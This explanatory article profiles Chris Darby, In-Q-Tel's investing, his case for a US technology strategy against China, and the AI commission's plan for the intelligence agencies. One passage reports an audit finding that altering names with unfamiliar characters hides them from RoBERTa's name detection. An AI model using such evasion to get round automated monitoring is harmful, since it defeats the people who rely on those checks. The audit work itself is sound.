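# Chris Darby on AI, US intelligence and technological competition with China

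## Chris Darby and how In-Q-Tel invests

Chris Darby is a technology executive who ran In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, from 2006 to 2023. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up. In 2020 and 2021 he argued publicly that the relative power of states now depends largely on commercial technology, that American private investors leave gaps that China fills, and that the US government should plan and invest accordingly.

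Darby's views carried weight mainly because of his job. In-Q-Tel's staff meet about a thousand young technology companies a year, many of them too new to have a head of sales, so he saw products well before most officials did. His long tenure also helped. He had been in his post for 14 years when he told a House hearing in 2020 that officials who change posts every two years struggle to build relationships. When he stepped down, Senator Mark Warner called him "a trusted voice" in business and government (In-Q-Tel, *IQT Announces CEO Transition*, 2023).

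Darby studied at the University of Western Ontario and began his career at the telephone-equipment maker Northern Telecom and at Bell Northern Research, then held several executive posts at Digital Equipment Corporation. He then ran three smaller companies: Interpath Communications, which hosted software for other businesses; @stake, an internet security consultancy that Symantec later bought; and Sarvega, which made networking and security products. Intel bought Sarvega in August 2005, and Darby became a vice president at Intel. He started at In-Q-Tel on September 18, 2006 (In-Q-Tel, 2006). Steve Bowsher, who had run the firm's investing from California, succeeded him on September 8, 2023, and Darby stayed on the board of trustees.

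### Why the CIA created an investment firm

The intelligence community is the US government agencies that gather and analyze intelligence, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The CIA had long worked with the research laboratories of large American corporations. By the late 1990s, Bowsher recalls in In-Q-Tel's *Seven Questions About the Future of IQT* (2023), the agency saw that invention was moving to thousands of startups funded by venture capital. Venture capital is private investment in young companies in exchange for part ownership. Most of these companies disappoint, so investors look for the few that might return many times their investment within about ten years.

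Those startups rarely sold anything to intelligence agencies. Government purchasing rules suited big contractors, and a startup that has to meet payroll next month cannot wait years for a contract. The CIA's director, George Tenet, and a career officer, Sue Gordon, wanted an outside body that could deal with startups on their own terms. In 1999 the agency created In-Q-Tel with money from Congress. Gordon insisted on the Q in the name, which refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.

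In-Q-Tel invests public money much as a venture fund does, but it seeks a different return. Bowsher told German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, that the firm's goal is "pilots and adoptions", meaning that government users try a product and some of them then keep it. The firm also welcomes profit, which it can reinvest.

### From a thousand meetings to a working product

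In-Q-Tel's staff first ask what an agency needs, then survey the market for companies that might supply it. Soon after he joined in 2006, Bowsher trained a group of associates to search newspapers, blogs and newsletters for promising firms and cold-call them, because he doubted that the business plans founders happened to send in were the best ones. In-Q-Tel writes up what it learns even about companies it turns down. A CIA science director told Bowsher that part of In-Q-Tel's value to him was "no surprises".

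Technical vetting comes next. One chief executive who went through it before Darby's time described a group of PhDs sitting in his office for two or three months. George Hoyem, then in charge of investments, said in a 2020 interview cited in Sherwood News' *Inside the CIA's Portfolio* that the firm made 50 to 60 investments a year, about one for every twenty companies it met. Typical deals ran from $1 million to $4 million, and 95% of the companies had never done business with the federal government.

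In its smaller deals, In-Q-Tel only buys shares. In larger ones it also pays for a "work program", in which the startup adapts its product to an agency's need and the agency tests it. In-Q-Tel wants dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or intelligence uses, so that ordinary customers can sustain the startup after the public money runs out. Outsiders see little of the work programs. Dugan (2021) discussed a $1.6 million payment, disclosed in In-Q-Tel's 2020 tax form, for development work by Wickr, an encrypted chat app. Dugan concluded that nobody outside really knew what such numbers meant.

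The next step is the pilot, which can go badly. Altaeros, a portfolio company, built an uncrewed blimp that carried a communications antenna. The blimp tore apart during a demonstration for an unnamed agency. The agency's staff suggested that Altaeros buy stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked. A commercial investor could have paid for a new blimp, but would have had a harder time getting the customer to help fix the problem.

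Darby illustrated the method with a story about Twitter at the February 2020 House Intelligence Committee hearing (*Emerging Technologies and National Security*, 2020). About twelve years earlier, a colleague had taken him to a small office in San Francisco, where three men showed him a message on a screen about having asparagus for lunch. Darby thought the visit was a waste of time, but his colleague said the platform would matter to the intelligence agencies in seven or eight years. The colleague advised investing in companies that could analyze what people wrote on Twitter, rather than in Twitter itself.

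In-Q-Tel did so, and one of its companies, Dataminr, used machine learning to pick out significant clusters of tweets. According to Fortune (2016), Dataminr's clients learned of the Paris attacks within five minutes, more than 45 minutes before the Associated Press tweeted about them. Another of its companies, Geofeedia, collected messages by location and marketed its ability to track activist protests. Darby did not mention that the foresight he described also helped build a market for monitoring demonstrators.

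### What the success figures can and cannot show

Darby told the hearing that In-Q-Tel had about 500 portfolio companies, that 78% of the portfolio had successfully piloted their technology, and that "fifty-seven percent of those companies" had gone on to adoption by the intelligence community. "Those companies" could mean the 390 that ran a pilot, which would put adoption at about 222 companies, or 44% of all investments. It could also mean the whole portfolio, which would put adoption at 285 companies, or 57%. Hoyem's figures from the same year, 70% piloted and about half adopted, do not show which he meant.

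On either reading, the rate looks high for young companies new to government, but this is partly because In-Q-Tel picks companies to fit a need that an agency has already described, and often pays for the test. Darby did not define adoption, which could mean anything from a tool that thousands of analysts use every day to a license for one office. The percentages also don't show how many of these products the agencies would have found and bought without In-Q-Tel, which is what a taxpayer would most want to know. Outsiders cannot verify the figures because the firm keeps some of its investments secret.

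Similar caution applies to In-Q-Tel's figures for the private money that follows its own. *In-Q-Tel CEO Summit* (2016), the firm's program for a February 2016 meeting of chief executives, available from The Intercept, gives a figure of about $15 in private money for every public dollar. By 2025 the firm's figure was around $40. But In-Q-Tel looks for companies with commercial prospects, and many of those would have raised money anyway, though some investors do treat its vetting as an endorsement.

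### AI investments and AI audits under Darby

The 2016 program also lists AI companies that were in the portfolio during Darby's tenure. They include Databricks, which processes very large data sets; Nervana Systems, a machine learning platform; Orbital Insight, which analyzes satellite images in bulk; and Cylance, which used AI to protect computers from attack. In 2023, the year Darby left, In-Q-Tel invested in Behavioral Signals, which sells software that analyzes voices for signs of emotion and stress. The company advertises that the software can "predict intent" and assess people before a polygraph test, but these are large claims and the source is its own marketing. By 2024 the portfolio also included the AI chip makers Groq and Cerebras, whose leaders appeared on a list of influential people in AI (In-Q-Tel, 2024).

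In-Q-Tel's two most famous investments are harder to credit to Darby. In 2003 it backed Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth. It also invested early in Palantir, the data-analysis company, most likely before Darby arrived.

In-Q-Tel also has a research arm, IQT Labs, which began auditing AI tools in 2021. Andrea Brennen, who led the work, complained that the intelligence community, in its June 2020 ethics framework for AI, had told agencies to reduce bias but not how to test for it or when to treat it as a serious risk. Her team set out to learn this by auditing tools.

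Their first subject was FakeFinder, a program their colleagues had built to predict whether a video is a deepfake, meaning one manipulated with AI. FakeFinder combined the predictions of six detection models that had done well in public competitions. In *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley describe three months of tests in 2021. The team came to believe that the training data behind five of the models contained only one kind of fake, the "face swap", in which one person's face replaces another's. The program gave users no indication of this, so an analyst could have fed it a different kind of fake and trusted the program when it found no manipulation. The team also found a flaw that would let an attacker take over the entire system without logging in.

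The law firm BNH.AI then tested two of the six models for bias. It borrowed a rule of thumb from American discrimination law that a model's detection rate for fakes in each protected group should be at least four-fifths of its rate in the comparison group. Both models met this standard for every group except South Asian faces, and the auditors suspected they had too few examples of those. Brennen and Ashley report a more worrying result in a later post, which is that one model wrongly flagged East Asian faces as fake at 6.44 times the rate for White faces. The auditors had labeled race and sex by eye on a small subset of videos, so the direction of that result is more reliable than the exact figure.

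The second audit tested how well RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, could find people's names in text. An analyst might use such software to list everyone mentioned in a pile of documents. Fischer recounts in *Interrogating RoBERTa* that the auditors took 13 English-language novels, replaced the characters' names with names common in other languages, and checked how many the model still recognized. They expected bias but found no significant amount in most languages. When they tried names in Saisiyat, a language of northern Taiwan, performance dropped. They concluded that the model was recognizing names by familiar groups of letters, not by grammar or context. Adding "son" to the Spanish name Sofía made it easier for the model to find, while adding three Saisiyat characters made it harder. Someone posting online could add such characters to a name to hide it from an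 automated search.

A third audit covered SkyScan, which photographs and labels aircraft. In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Brennen looks back on all three audits and advises auditors to examine a particular use of a model, since nobody can say how many missed names are too many without knowing what the list is for. In-Q-Tel was candid in publishing embarrassing faults in its own software, but the audits were narrow. The auditors looked for errors, bias and ways to break in, but did not examine whether an AI system might act against the people running it. They also worked on in-house prototypes and a free public model, so the audits did not cover the AI products that agencies took from portfolio companies.

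### Criticism of the firm and of Darby

Nick Sinai, a former US deputy chief technology officer who advised the investment firm Insight Partners, testified alongside Darby in 2020. He praised In-Q-Tel but said that there were "limitations to the model", noting that only a few of the companies he worked with had it as a co-investor. Many venture-backed companies, he said, reached the intelligence agencies years after they had sold to civilian departments and the military. Darby told the hearing that by the time a company has a vice president for federal sales, it is no longer In-Q-Tel's target. This is a partial answer, but it rather concedes Sinai's point, because he was worried about established companies that still could not sell to the agencies. Sinai wanted a central government office to test their products and guide them through clearances and contracts, which no fund making 50 or 60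 investments a year could do.

The *Wall Street Journal* raised a different objection in August 2016. Its investigation, quoted at length in Climateer Invest's *The CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in the Shadows* (2016), found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection with a company the firm had funded. The newspaper counted at least 17 such investments, and in three cases a trustee sat on the company's board. One of the three was Forterra, a virtual-reality startup. In-Q-Tel backed it in 2007, Darby's first full year, after a recommendation from Charles Boyd, a retired general who sat on both boards. Forterra closed in 2010 and its investors lost heavily. Boyd said he took no part in the decision and received only $5,000 from the company, as it was closing.

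In-Q-Tel replied that it cannot find good technology without well-connected trustees, and that trustees must disclose their ties and stay out of the reviews and votes. These rules are a reasonable safeguard against trustees approving deals for their own benefit. They do less to limit the influence of a recommendation from a colleague the other trustees know.

Criticism of Darby personally came later, over a company called Chain Bridge I, which filed in November 2021 to raise $200 million on the stock market. It was a "blank check" company, which raises money from investors first and then looks for a private business to buy. The Intercept (2022) reported that Darby chaired it while still running In-Q-Tel, that Bowsher had helped to create it, and that it planned to buy a national security technology company "poised to benefit" from defense spending. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute,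 a foreign policy think tank, called it "the revolving door on steroids". In-Q-Tel replied that its board had approved the venture in advance as outside activity, with conditions to keep it separate from In-Q-Tel. The filing came after Darby's 2020 testimony, so it is weak evidence of a motive for what he said there, but the venture did give him a private stake in the kind of spending he had recommended.

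### The firm since Darby

By 2025 In-Q-Tel had helped launch more than 800 companies, German reports. It had nearly 200 employees, about $1 billion in assets and around $100 million a year in new public money. Sherwood News calculated that without government grants the firm would have made a loss in 12 of 13 years. In-Q-Tel began expanding abroad under Darby and has offices in London, Sydney, Singapore and Germany. It also helps foreign companies enter the American market. Sven Kruck, co-chief executive of the German drone maker Quantum Systems, told Reuters in August 2026 that In-Q-Tel and other US investors had helped his company gain access in Washington and win work with the CIA and the FBI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*.

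The firm is also moving closer to the military. *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) describes an agreement that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced with the CIA and In-Q-Tel in October 2026. In-Q-Tel will scout for and vet technology in six areas, including applied AI, and the department will look for internal sponsors to adopt the technology that passes. The aim is to get prototypes to battlefield evaluation within 12 months. Finding a sponsor matters because a successful pilot does not guarantee adoption. By Darby's 2020 figures, between 105 and 168 companies had run successful pilots for the intelligence agencies but had not yet had their technology adopted.

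## The argument for a national technology strategy

Darby made his case for public investment in technology twice. He first made it in *The Unseen Conflict* (Darby, 2020), his written testimony for the February 2020 House hearing, where he spoke for himself and not for In-Q-Tel or the AI commission. He then published *The Innovation Wars* with Sarah Sewall, In-Q-Tel's executive vice president for policy, in the March/April 2021 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Most of the detail about neglected technologies comes from the testimony, while the essay gives the cost of the remedy.

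### Commercial networks as a source of power

Darby thought that officials in Washington saw technology mainly as a way to make better weapons and overlooked phone networks, power grids and payment systems. A modern country cannot run without these systems, and they give influence to whoever supplies them. He quoted Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, who told China's leader Jiang Zemin in 1994 that a nation without its own telephone-switching equipment was like one without its own military.

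Huawei's 5G equipment later became the standard example. Darby and Sewall wrote that Washington raised the alarm about it only in 2019, when no American company could sell a complete 5G network. US officials threatened to end intelligence cooperation with close allies that bought from Huawei, but had no attractive alternative to offer them. Darby and Sewall feared that China could take data from these networks or disrupt them in a crisis.

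Darby also thought of infrastructure in layers. Once a country has a Chinese 5G network, it can easily add Chinese mobile payments, surveillance cameras and the AI that analyzes the pictures. At the House Intelligence Committee hearing, Representative Joaquin Castro asked for the worst case if the United States fell behind. Darby pointed to Ecuador, which he said had imported a Chinese surveillance system based on the technology of SenseTime, an AI company that trained its algorithms on Chinese imagery. He said intelligence officers might call this an "influence op". He also said that Europe was moving to the Chinese payment services WeChat and Alipay, so its transactions would soon be settled through Shanghai.

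Darby gave no figures for the European claim. He also did not say who had built Ecuador's phone network, so his example shows a country buying Chinese surveillance technology, but not one layer leading to the next. Castro offered a better comparison, suggesting that the world might come to use Chinese technology the way it uses the American financial system. The United States enforces sanctions through that system, so this kind of power does exist.

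### What American investors avoid and China funds

According to Darby and Sewall, federal spending on research and development (R&D) fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.83% in 1994. Corporate R&D nearly doubled as a share of GDP over the same years, so they worried less about the total than about the kind of research being funded. Government had paid for open-ended work that eventually led to GPS and touchscreens, whereas companies mostly improved their existing products. Federal R&D was still below 1% of GDP in 2018, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Jim Himes.

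Startups funded by venture capital took over some of the riskier work. Darby called venture capital a "pattern recognition business" because investors back the kinds of company that have paid off before, above all software sold by subscription. They tend to avoid projects that have barely left a university laboratory and "hard tech" companies that need a lot of money before they can sell anything. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, writes in Foreign Affairs' *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026) that nearly half of new venture capital in 2024 went to software companies.

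Semiconductors were Darby's main example. American venture capitalists had funded chip companies for decades but stopped when the returns fell behind those in other sectors. Most of the remaining startups designed chips without owning a factory, and they had to have their most advanced chips made by TSMC or Samsung.

Darby used the term "commercialization gap" for the stage between publicly funded research and a product that sells, where private money is often missing. Asked which country handled this well, he named Israel, where technology passes smoothly from the military to companies, though he thought this was easier in a small, closely connected country. In the United States, he said, Chinese investors were filling the gap by funding startups formed at American universities, which receive $37 billion a year in federal research money.

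China's policy is military-civil fusion, which coordinates private companies, research bodies and the defense industry. Darby and Sewall explained that a company might get grants, government-backed loans, shared data or free office space. They cited a *Wall Street Journal* count of about $75 billion in state support for Huawei, including tax breaks and discounted land. Support on this scale lets a company sell good equipment at prices its competitors cannot match, and China's government does not need a return within ten years.

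When Himes asked the witnesses where investment was most lacking, Darby put two fields ahead of AI, answering that "all roads lead to two places, microelectronics and biotech". He feared that a country that gave up chips would risk losing everything built on them. He believed that China's long-term strategy was about biology, and that China would combine genetic data with AI to work on health, food and climate. He did include AI in his written testimony, but he asked for spending on talent and on the technology that AI depends on, and referred the reader back to microelectronics.

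Both choices have held up fairly well. Reif reports that China's drug industry now introduces new drugs nearly as fast as America's. China has also built the world's largest capacity for making the older chips used in cars and ordinary electronics, but it has not managed to make the most advanced chips, which companies use to train the strongest AI models.

### The remedy and what it would cost

Darby told Congress that the country needed a technology strategy written jointly by government and business. In their 2021 essay, Darby and Sewall proposed that officials begin with a "net assessment", a study of where technology and markets stand around the world, and then publish a few priorities. They suggested chips and biotechnology for the long term, and 5G or countering disinformation for the short term. Without such a process, they argued, money follows the Pentagon's budget because both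 parties reliably support it.

The essay also calls for moving more research out of the laboratory. It proposes commercialization offices at federal research institutions, most of which had none, although many universities did. It also proposes shared research facilities and national data sets for researchers and startups, because only the government and a few large companies held data in the quantities that AI requires. The proposal includes better privacy protection for the people in those data sets.

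The money would come through two funds. An early-stage fund, modeled on In-Q-Tel but with broader priorities, would invest $100 million to $500 million a year. A late-stage fund would invest $1 billion to $5 billion a year in companies ready to expand. Darby and Sewall based this second fund on the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in projects abroad. Private investors could join either fund's deals through "sidecar" investments.

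Together the funds would cost between $1.1 billion and $5.5 billion a year. That is 3% to 15% of the $37 billion that the government was spending on university research, and a smaller share of the whole federal research budget, which also pays for government laboratories and weapons development. But these sums leave out chip factories and packaging plants in the United States, the most expensive thing Darby had asked for in 2020. In 2022 Congress provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing through the CHIPS and Science Act, enough to pay for both funds at their upper limits for about seven years.

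### The objection that governments choose badly

At the hearing, Himes told Darby that Americans find it "culturally odd" for the government to invest in some companies and subsidize others, which is what people usually mean by industrial policy. Officials do not risk their own money, so they may favor companies with political friends or keep funding projects that have failed. And if investors left the chip business because returns were poor, taxpayers might well lose money there too.

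Darby replied by describing how In-Q-Tel works. It had asked the young chip companies in its portfolio what they lacked, and they named tools, packaging facilities and access to a factory. He then moved on to his story about Twitter, and Himes cut him off. His example is the start of a good answer, because a government that pays for a factory any company can use does not have to guess which company will win. But Darby did not say who would choose the projects or stop the bad ones. In-Q-Tel also has an easier task than a national fund would, because it starts from an agency's stated need.

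The rest of Darby's argument explains why a chip factory can be a poor investment for a venture fund and still be worth building. Investors count only the profits they can collect themselves. If a war cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, the whole American economy would suffer, but nobody pays the owner of an American factory for making that less likely. This is a reason for public funding, though it doesn't guarantee that officials would fund the right things.

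The essay also argues that the way the federal government supports young companies is unfair to taxpayers. Most of the support comes as grants, so taxpayers bear the cost of failures and get no share when a company succeeds. Darby and Sewall quoted the economist Mariana Mazzucato's remark that governments have "socialized risks but privatized rewards". If the government bought shares instead, it could reinvest its gains. It would have gains to reinvest only if enough of the companies did well, so buying shares doesn't answer the objection that the government might choose badly.

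### Parallel Wireless and the plan to beat Huawei

At the same hearing Darby named a company that he thought could help beat Huawei, so his judgment can be checked. Representative André Carson had asked about Attorney General William Barr's idea that the United States should buy shares in Nokia or Ericsson, Huawei's European competitors. Darby preferred to back newcomers. He said American companies already made handsets and the core of the network, but the country lacked the radio access network, the equipment that connects phones to that core. Startups were trying to make this equipment far more cheaply. Many of them relied on "open RAN", a set of common standards that lets a phone company combine parts from different suppliers.

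"Huawei is definitely beatable," Darby said. His example was Parallel Wireless, the only American company nominated for a 5G infrastructure award at that year's Mobile World Congress, the industry's main trade fair. In his written testimony he called the nomination "proof that the U.S. can compete" but did not mention that Parallel Wireless was in In-Q-Tel's portfolio. He did say so at the hearing.

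In mid-2022 Parallel Wireless laid off much of its staff. RCR Wireless News (2022) cited an outside estimate of 500 people, just over half the workforce, and The Mobile Network's *Parallel lives, but for how long?* reported hearing of cuts of up to 80%, which the company did not confirm. Nine months earlier the company had been talking about doubling in size, according to Fierce Network's *Parallel Wireless cuts staff, cites pace of open RAN adoption*. Its chief executive, Steve Papa, blamed the world economy, supply problems and the pace at which phone companies were adopting open RAN.

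The company survived, and in February 2026 Parallel Wireless (2026) announced the first commercial service on its newest system, a shared outdoor network in West Sussex, England. In April it announced further work with a phone company in Bosnia. But it has not weakened Huawei's position. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group (2026) found that Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung took 96% of worldwide revenue from radio access networks in the first half of 2026, with Huawei first. Huawei had also gained ground in 2025, as Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro* reports, and a Dell'Oro analyst expected little from networks that combine several suppliers. The aims of open RAN have also become more modest. Blackman (2026), in *Tuesday (telco diary)*, describes a shift from bringing in new suppliers toward agreeing on standard interfaces.

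Darby expected the contest over 5G and 6G to last ten years, so it is not quite over. He could also argue that help came late, because the CHIPS Act, which provided $1.5 billion for open networks, became law several weeks after the layoffs. But Papa's explanation, that phone companies were slow to buy, suggests a weakness in the remedy itself, since an investment fund can keep a startup in business without finding it any customers.

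### Whether China passed the United States in research spending

Darby and Sewall wrote that, on current trends, China would overtake the United States in R&D spending by 2025. Whether it did depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. OECD (2026) estimates that China's spending in 2024 was 102% of the American total after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. With the OECD's 2020 price levels, the figure is 90% to 95%. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States.

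Economists generally prefer the price-adjusted comparison, and according to the most recent one, the forecast came true a year early. Agarwal notes in *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* that the US National Science Board has acknowledged the OECD's finding. Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026) reports a more modest claim from China's own statisticians, who put 2025 spending at 3.93 trillion yuan, or about $584.5 billion at exchange rates. One of them called China the world's second-largest investor in R&D.

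ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calculates that the American share of world R&D fell from 69% in 1960 to below 30% in 2023. Much of the decline came from other countries growing richer, which no American strategy could have prevented. The United States also kept its lead in basic research. According to Reif, its university and government laboratories spent $78 billion on basic research in 2023, compared with $57 billion in China after adjusting for prices. In China's official figures for 2025, basic research was only about 7% of R&D spending, and most of the rest went to developing products. This fits Darby's view that the American weakness lay in what happens after the research.

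### What Washington has done since

The US government now invests in companies on a much larger scale than Darby and Sewall proposed. In December 2022, the Pentagon set up an Office of Strategic Capital to draw private money into technologies that matter for national security. The office makes loans of up to $150 million. Its loan program received less than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $20 billion for fiscal 2027. That is four times the upper limit for the essay's late-stage fund.

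The office also works through private investors, as in the essay's sidecar idea, except that here the government joins the private fund. *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund* (Mathews, 2026) describes one such commitment. In August 2026 the office invited private funds to apply for credit of $500 million to $1 billion each, which they would lend to the companies they invest in, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

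The government has also started buying shares directly. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted $27.6 billion across 37 deals between January 2025 and July 2026. By late October there were 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that appears in Chinese in 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026). In the best-known deal, the government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for about $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had been due to receive as CHIPS Act grants. The stake was once worth as much as $61 billion, and about $41 billion after the market fell.

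This is what Darby and Sewall meant by sharing the gains. With a grant, taxpayers would have had no part in that rise. But the gain is on paper, and Intel is a huge company already listed on the stock market, so its gain is little evidence of how well officials would choose startups. The process also falls short of a plan with a few stated priorities. One of the deals gave the government 35% of a company competing for oil business in Venezuela. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found that the stakes appear in no budget document and that no watchdog oversees them. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* lists that office's transparency and accountability among the issues for Congress, along with whether to let it buy shares too.

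### Reif's proposal for a government corporation

In an April 2026 essay, Reif agrees with much of Darby's diagnosis, including that American investors are impatient, but he worries more about damage to research. He criticizes the Trump administration for freezing university grants and discouraging foreign students, and wants the country to repair its basic science while learning to commercialize the results. He is also more candid about China's failings. Local governments there often support any company in a favored industry, which leads to overproduction and ruinous price competition. He still thinks China's heavy investment has more than made up for the waste so far.

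Reif counts In-Q-Tel among the federal programs that have had successes, but he calls them "piecemeal efforts" and says they depend too much on politics. His example is Sublime Systems, a startup with a cleaner way of making cement. The Biden administration gave it an $87 million grant in 2024, the Trump administration canceled the grant in 2025, and Sublime had to pause work on its first factory.

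He proposes that Congress create a single government corporation, run by a board whose members serve fixed terms. Like the funds in the 2021 essay, it would invest where private investors will not. It could also promise that the government would buy a product once it existed, the kind of help Parallel Wireless seems to have needed most.

Reif objects to the government's recent share purchases because a government that both owns and regulates a company can regulate it leniently or demand shares in return for approvals. The corporation he proposes could also invest in startups, so he is relying on its board's independence to prevent the same abuses. The board could protect projects if a new president opposed them, but not if Congress stopped funding them. Reif does not say how much money the corporation would need, but he does say that a first commercial pilot plant can cost billions of dollars.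 A single plant could therefore use up a year's budget for Darby and Sewall's late-stage fund.

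## The AI commission's plan for intelligence agencies

Darby helped write a plan for the intelligence agencies as one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 to recommend ways of developing AI for national security. Members of Congress and the executive branch nominated the commissioners, and Senator Mark Warner nominated Darby. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

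The preface to the commission's *Final Report* states that the commissioners reached consensus on their recommendations, so Darby shares responsibility for the plan, but the text doesn't show which parts he wrote or argued for. The plan for intelligence is in chapter 5. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021), published that January, two months before the final report, also contains a full version. The *Final Report Executive Summary* repeats the main points but omits some details.

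### Why intelligence stood to gain most

The commissioners wrote that intelligence would benefit from AI "more than any other national security mission". Agencies collect and sort information, and the number of sensors was growing so fast that their data could overwhelm analysts. Software could search satellite images, translate messages, and recognize people by their faces, voices or way of walking.

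The commissioners most emphasized "data fusion", which means combining different kinds of information. An intercepted phone call is more useful when combined with a satellite image of the place the caller is describing. But the agencies kept such material in separate systems, and people often had to move it from one to another by hand.

Another reason was defensive, since other countries were adopting the same tools, which could help them deceive American analysts or expose American sources.

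The commissioners didn't support "more than any other" by comparing intelligence with other missions, such as logistics or cyber defense, but the claim is plausible because so much of an analyst's material is text and images. They also wrote that AI would help to find "needles in haystacks", but better sorting can only find information that somebody has already collected. It won't reveal a decision that a foreign leader has told nobody about.

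### The goals for 2025 and 2030

The first goal was for the agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Their staff would have basic digital skills, and the computing and software to use AI at every stage of the work, from deciding what to collect to delivering the finished analysis. The agencies were to start automating at once. They would run all available data through AI before an analyst reviewed it, and would issue each finished analysis in two versions, one for people and one that other agencies' software could read.

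The plan would give more power to technologists under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies. The director's head of science and technology would become chief technology officer for the whole intelligence community, set common technical standards and lead purchasing reform. A new council would weigh the risk of adopting a tool against the risk of going without it. Agencies would normally accept each other's software approvals.

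The commissioners also wanted more intelligence on foreign science and technology and a senior official to coordinate its collection. They recommended applying AI to open sources, such as news, social media, company reports and commercial satellite images, and making these sources part of ordinary analysis.

The commission wanted the agencies to have a continuous flow of intelligence from every source by 2030. Software that constantly learned would analyze it and make predictions, and would lead more of the analysis as analysts came to trust it. As an example, the commissioners cited the US military's Northern Command, which had combined dozens of data sets to find COVID-19 hotspots. That is encouraging, but foreign governments are harder to analyze than an epidemic because they can hide their plans and change them when they learn they are being watched.

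The final summary keeps the proposals for stronger technology leadership, open sources, scientific intelligence and closer teamwork between people and machines. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) confirms that the final report also kept the 2025 goal for the agencies. The summary doesn't mention the 2030 goal.

### What would change for an analyst

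Suppose an analyst has to find out whether a foreign army has moved missile launchers to a port. Without AI, she looks through satellite images, searches a separate system for intercepted messages, waits for translations, asks another office for reports from human sources, and then writes a paper.

Under the commission's plan, software on a drone or satellite would pick out the images most likely to matter and send those first. Other programs would translate the intercepts, compare them with social media posts and shipping records, and mark urgent items according to conditions the analyst had set. The system could also redirect a satellite for a second look. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank backed by Schmidt, later added that generative AI could keep revising the instructions to collectors and give them quick feedback on their sources. The analyst would have more time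 to consider whether the launchers were decoys and why the army had moved them.

Suppose 100 out of a million images show a launcher, and the program finds 95% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other images. It would correctly flag 95 images and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

The analyst has to check only 1,095 images instead of a million, but she never sees the five launchers that the program missed. If the army learned to cover its launchers in a way that fooled the program, she might miss all 100. In-Q-Tel's auditors worried about a similar blind spot in FakeFinder, the deepfake detector.

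The commissioners told the agencies to decide deliberately which tasks a person should do alone, which a machine should do alone, and which they should do together.

### The commission's safeguards

In chapter 7 the commissioners asked for "justified confidence" in AI systems. Agencies should have good evidence that a system works before they depend on it, and more evidence the more they depend on it. The commissioners thought the usual ways of testing software were inadequate for AI. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish measures of performance and keep them up to date. Agencies would record the task they had tested a system for, test it again before using it for another, and keep monitoring it. Each national security agency would also have a full-time senior official for responsible AI. At the time, only the Department of Defense had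 one, and elsewhere volunteers did the work part-time.

The commissioners also warned that people trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. This is a problem for their 2030 goal, in which agencies give machines more of the analysis as trust grows. An analyst may trust a program because she has never seen it fail, but she doesn't see the launchers it misses. Measured error rates would be a better basis for deciding how much of the work to give a machine.

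Chapter 8 mostly concerns the rights of people in the United States. AI can reveal a lot about a person's life by combining data on their location, web browsing and payments, and private companies hold much of this data. Under the draft, an office in each agency would review new systems for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. Outside laboratories would test systems that could affect Americans, and this testing would be compulsory for high-stakes systems. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog, would see systems before agencies used them. The final summary keeps better auditing, more public information and a way for people to challenge decisions, but omits outside testing.

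These protections largely leave out foreign intelligence, which is most of what the CIA and NSA do. The draft would require the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, but not the foreign intelligence agencies, to report publicly on each new AI system. Chapter 8 would do little to help a foreigner whom software wrongly identified as a threat. That person would depend on how well the agencies had tested their own systems.

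### Why agencies were slow to adopt new technology

Darby gave his own view of the agencies at the February 2020 House Intelligence Committee hearing, focusing more on people and habits than on AI. He said companies had 25-year-old vice presidents, while the government expected people to serve 25 or 30 years before reaching its senior ranks. He wanted younger staff to rise faster and to move easily between government and business. The two-year rotations he complained of were another obstacle to trust. He had once suggested that the Director of National Intelligence open a large office in Silicon Valley, so that officials would meet engineers while dropping their children off at school.

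He otherwise praised the agencies for making "tremendous strides" in using open sources and commercial cloud computing. He thought they should stop penalizing staff for taking risks that didn't succeed, except in certain areas, which he didn't name, where failure was unacceptable.

Nick Sinai, the investment adviser who testified beside him, put more blame on contracts and security clearances. *Prepared Statement by Nick Sinai* criticizes systems integrators, the big contractors that build and run government computer systems. Agencies rely on them to vet new technology, but the integrators lose money when a commercial product replaces work they bill for. Sinai imagined a contractor that an agency pays $200 million a year. If its executive found a way to do the job for $100 million and charged only that, he wrote, the company would fire the executive.

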